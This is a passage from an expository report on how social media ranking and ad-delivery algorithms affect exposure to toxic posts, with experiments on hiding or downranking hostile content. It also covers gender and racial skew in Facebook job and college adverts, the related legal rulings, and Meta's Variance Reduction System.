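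Because its users were simulated, the audit provides no evidence about whether the feed persuades or distresses people. It also doesn't establish how much toxic content the average person sees, because all the accounts were new and the researchers told the agents to take some action at least once every five posts. Ranking algorithms often treat time spent on a post as a signal. People linger out of interest or irritation, but the agents' time on a post depended on how long GPT-4o took to answer. Any bias in how GPT-4o plays a conservative or a progressive could also affect what X showed next. This bias should largely cancel out when comparing accounts that share a persona and differ only in stated age, but not when comparing left-leaning accounts with right-leaning ones.

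### Whether a chronological feed is a neutral baseline

All these amplification figures use a chronological feed as the baseline, but the algorithm has partly shaped that feed too. People tend to follow accounts that they see in their ranked feeds, and posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds. If ranking has already led someone to follow twenty angry commentators, comparing the two feeds will show little amplification of anger. Studies of existing users may therefore underestimate the total effect of ranking. This problem affected Twitter's original control group less, because its members had never had a ranked timeline of their own.

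The AI agents started with new accounts, but this did not avoid the problem, because they chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. Any political tilt in those suggestions would have entered the baseline. This may help explain why right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one in the agents' chronological feeds, while liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about the same margin in the chronological feeds of Gauthier and colleagues' participants. The periods, the labels and the users' politics also differed.

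The two feeds also contain different posts. X's chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, while the ranked one adds posts from strangers, so comparing them measures the combined effect of reordering posts and adding strangers' posts. On Facebook, a chronological feed may include every post from every group and page a person has joined, which favors whoever posts most. Iyer and Schroeder consider this a poor baseline for strong claims about the algorithm, and they expect that a chronological feed containing only friends' original posts would perform very differently. Facebook's algorithm looked good at limiting untrustworthy sources partly because the chronological feed showed so many posts from them.

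Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked timeline. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Compared with this timeline, Twitter's algorithm amplified hostility but also showed people more tweets from their political opponents.

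## What happens when toxic posts are hidden or ranked lower

In other experiments, researchers have tried to isolate the effect of hostile posts by hiding them or ranking them lower while leaving most of the feed unchanged. The results matter to platforms because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility towards political opponents. Most of these experiments use a classifier to identify the posts, so its mistakes affect the findings.

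### What Perspective and Detoxify count as toxic

Perspective API is a free online service that returns a toxicity score for any text. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day from researchers, newspapers and others. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, which researchers can download and run themselves. The company Unitary trained it on comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

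Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API, points out that the people labelling the training comments could call a comment toxic if it met either condition alone. Toxicity also differs from hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as religion. A politely worded case for expelling a minority is hate speech but can get a low toxicity score. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text and has no information about who is speaking to whom.

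The main hiding experiments used a toxicity score of about 0.3 as the cut-off, while Perspective's developers suggest 0.7 for research on harassment. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence claiming that women are less clever than men. It contains no abusive words, and Detoxify scores it 0.63, so a cut-off of 0.3 would hide it but one of 0.7 would not.

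Hartmann and colleagues dispute the claim that a Perspective score of 0.3 means three readers in ten would call the text toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, and the share in real feeds is far lower. Suppose that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being toxic in such a set, or odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, about 2.3 to 1. In a feed where only 5% of posts are toxic, those odds are multiplied by 0.05 ÷ 0.95, which gives about 0.12 to 1, or an 11% chance. The calculation assumes that the classifier separates toxic from harmless posts equally well in both places.

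Perspective's scores have also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts for testing language models, 49% fewer were labelled toxic. An apparent drop in toxicity on a platform could likewise come from a change in the classifier.

### Errors that affect some groups more than others

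Perspective has a history of scoring African American English as toxic disproportionately often, and researchers have found the same problem in academic classifiers. A platform that hid every post above a cut-off score would therefore probably hide more harmless posts by Black users than by white users. The raters, their instructions and the choice of comments are all possible causes, but Hartmann and colleagues cannot explain the disparity because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were.

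Perspective also flags too many posts about gay and transgender people, and too many uses of slurs that the groups they targeted have reclaimed. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. It published the finding and ran a competition to reduce the problem, which is unusual for a commercial provider. Perspective also misses much of the hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97.

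Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Nothing has clearly replaced it. Detoxify covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it. Newer open models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, let users write their own definition of harmful content, so two studies that use the same model may measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which researchers can compare with the scores of new classifiers. After the closure, nobody will be able to exactly repeat experiments that used Perspective.

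### Hiding toxic posts from 742 people

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter adverts, and had them install a browser extension. The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid posts, comments and replies that scored above 0.3 for toxicity, but only for 391 participants chosen at random. Other content moved up to fill the gap, usually within half a second. The extension sent no signal to the platforms, and their algorithms kept offering both groups equally toxic content.

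The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms offered, and the average toxicity score of what people saw fell by 73%. It did not work on phones, so the researchers estimate that it removed only 4.4% of everything participants would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Change in active minutes per day | −1.3 (−9.2%) | −0.4* | −0.6 (−6.8%) |
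| Change in visits per day | −0.5* | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Change in adverts per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.5 (−6%) | Not measured |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The drop in use went beyond the posts the extension removed. On Facebook, people scrolled through 23% less content, even counting the hidden posts. This is hard to reconcile with Jigsaw's definition, under which toxic comments drive people away.

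Participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The researchers conclude that toxicity is contagious. People may pick up a hostile tone from others, or participants may have had fewer insults to answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The study's design may have exaggerated the effects. When the extension hid a toxic comment, it often hid the replies too, including harmless ones. On Twitter, it also opened the "show more replies" sections for both groups. Twitter puts more of the toxic replies there, so the comparison group probably saw more toxicity than ordinary users do. The participants were also heavy desktop users, and people who mostly scroll on a phone may behave differently.

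The results suggest that platforms lose money by hiding toxic posts. The researchers estimate that Facebook and Twitter lost about $440 in advertising revenue across all users during the experiment, but the loss would be large across hundreds of millions of accounts. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, but there is little evidence of how much. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit. A platform that acted alone could therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals, and other sites would get part of the benefit of calmer users.

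### Replacing the ranking with random posts in India

A far larger experiment also suggests that reducing toxicity conflicts with keeping users. Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like Indian platform with nearly 200 million users. The platform replaced its personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for one million people, while another four million kept the usual ranking. Kalra used Perspective to identify toxic posts and focused on the political ones, which mainly attacked India's Muslim minority.

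In the first month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. They viewed 35 fewer posts overall, 14% below the other group's average of 247. The toxic share of the posts they viewed therefore fell by only about 15% (0.73 ÷ 0.86 = 0.85), and roughly half of the reduction in toxic posts came from people viewing fewer posts overall.

They also shared 20% fewer toxic posts, though the number they saw fell by more. They shared the toxic posts they did see at an 18% higher rate. Kalra attributes this to users who already liked such posts and searched for them when the feed stopped showing them. These users were also likely to leave the platform, and they reported spending more time on other platforms. In Kalra's model of their behaviour, a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. A survey of about 8,000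 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

The experiment removed personalisation for every subject, including music and romance, so the 35% loss is the effect of making the whole feed random. A platform that removed only toxic posts would probably lose much less.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Ranking a post lower is milder than hiding it, because people who scroll far enough can still find it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested lower ranking on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. They focused on partisan hostility more than rudeness. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between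 the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of participants' feeds.

Two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, began with three days of normal feeds, followed by a week of treatment. In the first (727 participants), a browser extension moved hostile posts down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second (529 participants), it moved hostile posts that matched the reader's politics up the feed, and exposure rose by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings ended 2.1 degrees higher among people who saw fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and 2.5 degrees lower among people who saw more (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions,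 as the researchers had predicted.

In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by five points out of 100 and sadness by nearly four when hostile posts were ranked lower. A survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, and they infer that any effect on engagement would be small, but their results do not rule out a larger one. People reposted 0.46% of posts when the extension moved hostile ones down, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The experiment was too small to distinguish this drop of more than a third from chance.

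In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives between September 2024 and February 2025. One alternative used Perspective to move up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. The researchers left profanity out of the formula because the profanity classifier flagged too many constructive posts. The other three added or swapped in news from credible sources, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

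Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that measure, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization by more, 0.042 standard deviations, while the one that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that moving toxic posts down matters, because the difference between those two rankings could easily be due to chance.

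Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less hostile feed does not always reduce use. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall, mainly with the rankings that inserted news or challenged stereotypes. The study found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

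The experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reduced the uncivil language participants saw, but only as a side effect of showing them fewer like-minded sources. It did not directly test removing hostility, so its earlier null result does not necessarily contradict these small effects.

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could write a whole ranking algorithm instead of altering a company's. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 American users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Each person received a feed that favoured engaging posts, a chronological feed, or a "diversified" feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very prolific accounts. The engagement feed showed more toxic posts than either of the other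 two. After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

It is unclear how directly the diversified feed acted on toxic posts. Northwestern says the design included making them less likely to appear. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, the algorithm made no decisions about content and only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. If the second description is right, a platform could reduce toxicity without using a classifier to judge each post, and so avoid some of the errors classifiers make with dialect and slurs. Bluesky's users lean left, so users of other platforms may respond differently.

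### Why a count of toxic posts does not give the harm

A researcher could measure toxicity much more easily by downloading a platform's posts and counting those above a toxicity cut-off. Kellogg Insight, for example, reports that 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic. But this figure doesn't show how many people saw them. If 6% of posts are toxic and the ranking shows each toxic post to 10 people and every other post to 100, toxic posts get 0.6% of all views. If those audience sizes are swapped, they get 39%.

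View counts still don't measure harm, because people respond to toxic posts in different ways. The most committed users in Kalra's study went looking for them, whereas hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with them. Some people reply to defend the target, and a classifier may then count their reply as another hostile post.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues studied readers' reactions in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they were not paid to do so. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a future task. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a comparable neutral one. Profanity made no significant difference to the amount, and people found the profane post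 more entertaining than a milder version. Readers can therefore dislike or enjoy a post with a high toxicity score, and they may click in either case.

Hiding toxic posts may also make some people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran another six-week experiment with a browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, once during the 2024 election campaign and again in 2025. For two groups, the extension hid posts and comments with Perspective scores above 0.33. For one of them, it also hid language that treats opponents as inferior or less than human. For a third group, it hid a similar amount of content at random, and a fourth group saw everything. The random group improves on the 2022 experiment by showing whether people react to losing toxic posts or to losing posts of any kind.

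Hiding toxic posts reduced toxic content from 7.8% of what people saw to almost nothing. Symptoms of anxiety and depression among these people, measured with standard clinical questionnaires, rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the two control groups, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and one point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12 percentage points, from a baseline of about 31% across the sample. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. Symptoms were still higher in a follow-up survey twelve weeks after the start.

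The researchers' main explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People can learn from even a hostile post what their friends and political allies are arguing about. In line with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave's six-week survey.

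The main result needs to be replicated. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, only 664 completed the six-week survey and used the extension enough to be included in the analysis. Dropout did not depend on the treatment, but the people who remained may not be typical. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample. However, they used a different questionnaire, and only one of their five rankings moved toxic posts down.

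The mental health study also measured effects only on people reading the feed, so it did not count harm to the people toxic posts attack or violence the posts may encourage. Its researchers cite strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes. They suggest two options that they did not test. Platforms could put a warning over toxic posts and let users choose whether to open them, or moderate posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

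## Who is shown job adverts on Facebook

Facebook's algorithms choose which adverts to show each user, so they affect who hears of a vacancy. Delivery skew is the difference between the mix of people an advertiser targeted and the mix who saw the advert. For example, an employer can target equal numbers of men and women and still reach nine men for every woman.

### How an advert reaches a person

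The advertiser first writes the advert, chooses an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as reaching the most people or getting the most applications. The audience may be every adult in a region, or a list of names and addresses that Facebook matches to accounts. In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop letting employers select people by age, gender or postcode, but an audience can still be lopsided by accident, for example when an employer uploads a list of past applicants who are mostly men.

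Whenever a user's feed has space for an advert, Facebook holds an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that user. It usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, spreading the budget over the advert's run. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's explanation that the advert with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the bid, an estimate of how likely people are to act on the advert, and the advert's quality and relevance to the user.

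A simplified auction shows how a job advert can be shown to more men than women. Each advertiser's bid is multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, and the highest result wins. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click, and the software predicts that a man has a 3% chance of clicking and a woman 2%. Showing the advert is worth 6 cents for the man and 4 cents for the woman. If a rival advertiser's bid is worth 5 cents for either, the employer wins the auction for the man and loses the one for the woman. Across many similar auctions, a small difference in predictions can produce an almost entirely male audience.

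The same thing can happen when the predictions are equal. If both have a 3% chance of clicking, but rivals bid 5 cents to reach the man and 7 cents to reach the woman, the employer again reaches only the man. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a field test in which they advertised careers in science and technology. Ali and colleagues recount that the adverts reached more men than women, although Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker proposed that this happened because women cost more to reach.

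Ali and colleagues ran identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. An employer who spends little on an advert can therefore reach a more male audience without choosing to.

### Two adverts, one audience

Ali and colleagues tested whether an advert's content also affects who sees it by running different adverts in pairs, at the same time and with the same budget and target audience. They then compared the audiences of the two adverts, since any difference would have to come from how Facebook handled their content. The researchers didn't treat an uneven audience alone as evidence against Facebook, because if more men than women were online at the time, both adverts should reach more men.

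The audience for a bodybuilding advert was over 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics advert was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the images. When researchers swapped them partway through a run, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at much the same rates as before.

This suggested that software was classifying the images, so the researchers took images likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still detect the image. Among all American users, the invisible "male" images reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for the invisible "female" ones. With a smaller, preselected audience, the figures were 43% and 39%. The gap was probably wider with the larger audience because the software had more users to select from.

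The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, linking each advert to real vacancies. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

The equal budgets don't completely remove the effect of price. If the software expects few people of either sex to click on an advert, it will lose more of the expensive auctions, and so the advert may reach fewer women even if the software predicts nothing about gender. But raising the daily budget from $1 to $50 changed the share of men by only about ten percentage points, while the lumber and cashier adverts differed by 75 points.

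The racial figures are less certain. Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not its race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location. They used only one such arrangement for the job adverts, so greater demand for taxi work around Charlotte, for example, could look like a racial difference. For housing adverts, they also ran a version with the locations swapped, which removes this problem, and still found audiences ranging from 51% to 72% Black.

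These were the researchers' own adverts, and other adverts for lumber jobs may reach different people. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes a similar experiment in Europe, in which Facebook also showed job adverts to stereotyped audiences.

### Jobs that need the same skills

Facebook could reply that lumber companies need people with relevant experience, and that most of those people are men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this defence by pairing adverts for jobs that need similar qualifications at employers whose workforces differ in gender make-up. The two adverts should reach similar proportions of men and women if the software only matches people to jobs they can do, and different proportions if it also reproduces the existing make-up of each workforce.

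| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% male) | Instacart (over 50% female) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% female) | Netflix (35% female in technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (car dealerships: 18% female) | Reeds Jewelers (jewellery shops: 62% female) |

The figures for sales associates describe the industry, not the employer. The researchers ran each pair of adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, three times on each platform with different audiences. They used neutral images such as company logos and asked both platforms to find people likely to respond.

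On Facebook, the gender mix of the audiences differed significantly in all nine trials. Imana and colleagues report that for the driver and engineer jobs, the difference matched the companies' existing workforces, so Domino's adverts reached proportionally more men than Instacart's, and Netflix's reached proportionally more women than Nvidia's.

On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials showed a statistically significant difference, and it was barely significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result in nine trials about 37% of the time. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' county, using an audience built much like that of Ali and colleagues. In the trials for which they list the counts, they couldn't infer gender for 31% to 44% of views.

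A platform could pass the two-employer comparison even if it showed both engineering adverts mostly to men. This doesn't seem to have happened on LinkedIn, at least in the trial for which Imana and colleagues give figures. Women made up about 53% of the identifiable viewers of both the Nvidia and Netflix adverts, almost exactly their share of the list the researchers uploaded.

Imana and colleagues also asked whether employers cause the skew on Facebook by requesting applicants instead of views. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of nine trials. The employer's choice of objective may therefore increase the skew, but it doesn't explain all of it. The cause matters legally because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American platforms broad immunity for content that others publish. Facebook has argued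 in court that advertisers are "wholly responsible" for deciding where, how and when to publish their adverts.

### College adverts and Equal Rights Center v. Meta

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann later adapted the method to study race and education in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), pairing for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of the student body at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have also been accused of targeting racial minorities, and earlier research found that their students earn less and default on loans more often than comparable students elsewhere. Seeing more adverts for these colleges may therefore be a disadvantage.

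Each pair consisted of a for-profit and a public college, both offering online degrees and neither very selective. The researchers again inferred race from location, but this time they repeated every comparison with the locations swapped between races. With neutral images, the for-profit advert reached a higher proportion of Black users in all six trials, and the difference was significant in five. The gap grew when the researchers used the colleges' own style of advert, with students' faces. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, it went from 7 to 11 percentage points in one pair of trials. The for-profit colleges' real adverts more often showed Black students and the public colleges' more often showed white students, which probably gave the software more information for choosing who saw each advert.

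The researchers also tested adverts for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. An advert for one of them, DeVry, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three universities.

The study ran from April 2023 to April 2024. Meta had already begun, under a settlement with the Justice Department, to introduce a system meant to even out who sees housing, job and credit adverts, but not education adverts. The earlier American results for job adverts may therefore be out of date.

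A lawsuit now makes much the same claim about college adverts. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, filed its *Complaint* (2025) in the District of Columbia's Superior Court on 11 February 2025, accusing Meta of racial discrimination in access to higher education. The group alleges that Meta steers adverts for for-profit colleges to Black users and adverts for public colleges to white users, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which is part of the group's legal team. The group is suing under the District's Human Rights Act and consumer protection law, not federal law.

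Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2025, as ECBAWM (2025), another of the group's law firms, reported. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, calls the case the first challenge to racial segregation in Meta's education adverts and notes that the court described the alleged conduct as "archetypal" discrimination. But at this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the decision doesn't establish that Meta discriminated. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in September 2025.

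In a similar American complaint, Real Women in Trucking (2022) asked the EEOC to investigate what it called systemic gender and age discrimination in Facebook's job advertising.

### The Dutch and French rulings

The main evidence in Europe came from the campaign group Global Witness, which placed adverts for real jobs on Facebook in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa. Across the six countries, 91% of the people who saw adverts for mechanics were men and 79% of those who saw adverts for preschool teachers were women, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*.

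An audience may be mostly male because more men were online or women cost more to reach, so percentages like these are weaker evidence than a paired comparison. Comparing the two jobs partly addresses this problem, since a shortage of female users could explain the mechanic figure but would make the 79% female audience for the preschool adverts harder to explain. The trials do not separate skew from differences in qualifications, because mechanics and preschool teachers need different training. The six-country averages may hide large differences between countries.

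Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights organisation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job adverts to Dutch users. The complaint also alleged age discrimination, according to the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, but the finding concerned gender.

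As Prakken d'Oliveira describes the institute's reasoning, showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and the Global Witness trials were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. The complainants did not have to show how the algorithm worked. The institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it found, and that Meta had not shown that it did so. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use gender data, but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping.

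This division of the burden of proof helps complainants considerably, because outsiders can measure who sees an advert but only Meta can examine why. The ruling therefore rests partly on Meta's failure to produce evidence. The institute didn't inspect the algorithm and identify a discriminatory rule.

The institute's rulings are not legally binding, although HCAMag describes this one as an order to change the algorithm. The complainants would have to go to court to force a change.

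The Global Witness trials also led to complaints from a French women's organisation, Fondation des Femmes, according to KVIA. The French equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts treats users differently because of their gender and amounts to indirect discrimination, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make job adverts non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Such recommendations are not binding either. Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

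When Global Witness published its results in 2023, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not allow employers to target adverts by gender. That reply addressed what employers can do, but these trials concerned what Facebook did after the employer had chosen an audience. Ali and colleagues argue that limits on targeting may give delivery algorithms more influence, because employers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice to the platform.

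### Whether delivery follows real interests

Facebook gave Global Witness a more serious defence, which is that its system tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most. If more men than women want to work as mechanics, even an accurate system that aims for clicks will show the adverts mostly to men. None of these audits measured how many people of each sex wanted the jobs. Even the comparison between Domino's and Instacart doesn't rule out a difference in interest, because men and women who are equally able to do both jobs may differ in which they prefer.

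Differences in users' interests don't easily explain some of the evidence, though. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, women were more likely than men to click but were still shown fewer adverts. The transparent images are stronger evidence against Facebook's defence. Users saw the same white square whichever image the advert contained, so they had no reason to respond differently, yet the audiences differed by 14 percentage points. Facebook's software was selecting users based on its own prediction of who would be interested.

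The guess may also be unfair to individuals even if it is right about men and women on average. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 men and 50 of the 10,000 women in an audience would apply for a mechanic's job. The employer can afford to reach 5,000 people, and the platform chooses them by gender alone.

| | 91% of viewers are men | Half of viewers are men |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an interested man sees the advert | 45.5% | 25% |
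| Chance that an interested woman sees it | 4.5% | 25% |
| Expected applicants | About 230 | About 138 |

With the skewed audience, a woman who wants the job is about ten times less likely to see the advert than a man who wants it. But the employer gets many more applicants for the same money, so a platform paid to find applicants has a reason to use gender or a close proxy for it. Better information about individuals would reduce this conflict. If the platform had data on which women had trained as mechanics, it could show them the advert without showing it to thousands of people who don't want the job.

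The audits counted the people who saw the adverts, and didn't measure applications or jobs lost. Women who want to be mechanics can look for vacancies elsewhere, but Ali and colleagues point out that users have little way of finding out what Facebook has decided not to show them. When jobs were advertised in newspapers, a woman could buy a paper aimed at men and read its job pages. On Facebook she can remove some of the interests the company has assigned to her, but she can't correct an inference that she isn't interested in something.

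A critic quoted by AppleMagazine argues that a group's past lack of interest is no reason to deny its members the opportunity, especially when the advert is for a job. Past clicks are also a poor measure of interest if the platform influenced who could click. If Facebook rarely shows mechanic adverts to women, it collects little evidence about which women would respond, so its predictions may keep repeating the old pattern even as women's interests change.

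## Meta's system for evening out who sees adverts

In January 2023 Meta began using its Variance Reduction System to reduce delivery skew in American housing adverts. The system compares the people who see an advert with the people the advertiser aimed at, and changes Meta's bids if the two groups differ. Meta built it to settle a federal lawsuit and later applied it to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require.

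### The housing settlement

The case began in 2018 with a complaint inside the Department of Housing and Urban Development that Facebook's advertising broke the Fair Housing Act. It reached the courts on 21 June 2022, when the US Department of Justice accused Meta of disparate treatment and disparate impact. The first claim was that Meta designed algorithms that relied on users' protected traits, and the second was that the algorithms affected protected groups differently.

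The two sides had already agreed terms, and a federal court in New York approved them six days later. In the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to build a system that would reduce skew by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. According to the department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed.

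The Fair Housing Act also forbids discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the system does not correct for any of these. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced the launch for housing adverts on 9 January 2023 and the extension to American job and credit adverts that October.

### How the system measures and corrects an audience

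The measure that Meta calls variance has little to do with the variance of ordinary statistics. It is the share of an advert's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the audience to match a baseline. An impression is one showing of an advert to one user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

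variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

Meta calculates the eligible share by weighting each person in the target audience by the number of adverts of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw 30,000 adverts and the women 20,000, men's eligible share is 60%. A housing advert with 60% of its impressions going to men then has a variance of zero. The weighting accounts for Meta having more chances to show an advert to people who use its platforms heavily, but it also means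 that groups who use them less can expect to see fewer housing adverts.

Once an advert has run for long enough, the system repeatedly measures its variance and multiplies Meta's bid on the advertiser's behalf by a further number. This raises or lowers the advert's chance of winning the auction.

In the simplified job-advert auction used earlier, an employer's advert was worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman, and a rival's was worth 5 cents for either. If the system raises the bid for the woman by 30%, the advert is worth 5.2 cents for her and she sees it. If it lowers the bid for the man by 20%, the advert is worth 4.8 cents for him and neither of them sees it. Both changes make the audience more even.

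A machine learning model raises or lowers each bid. Its inputs include the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. The summary presumably correlates with those traits, since otherwise the adjustments could not change the mix of people who see an advert. Meta does not tell advertisers what the adjustments were or what they cost.

### The targets and the outside reviewer

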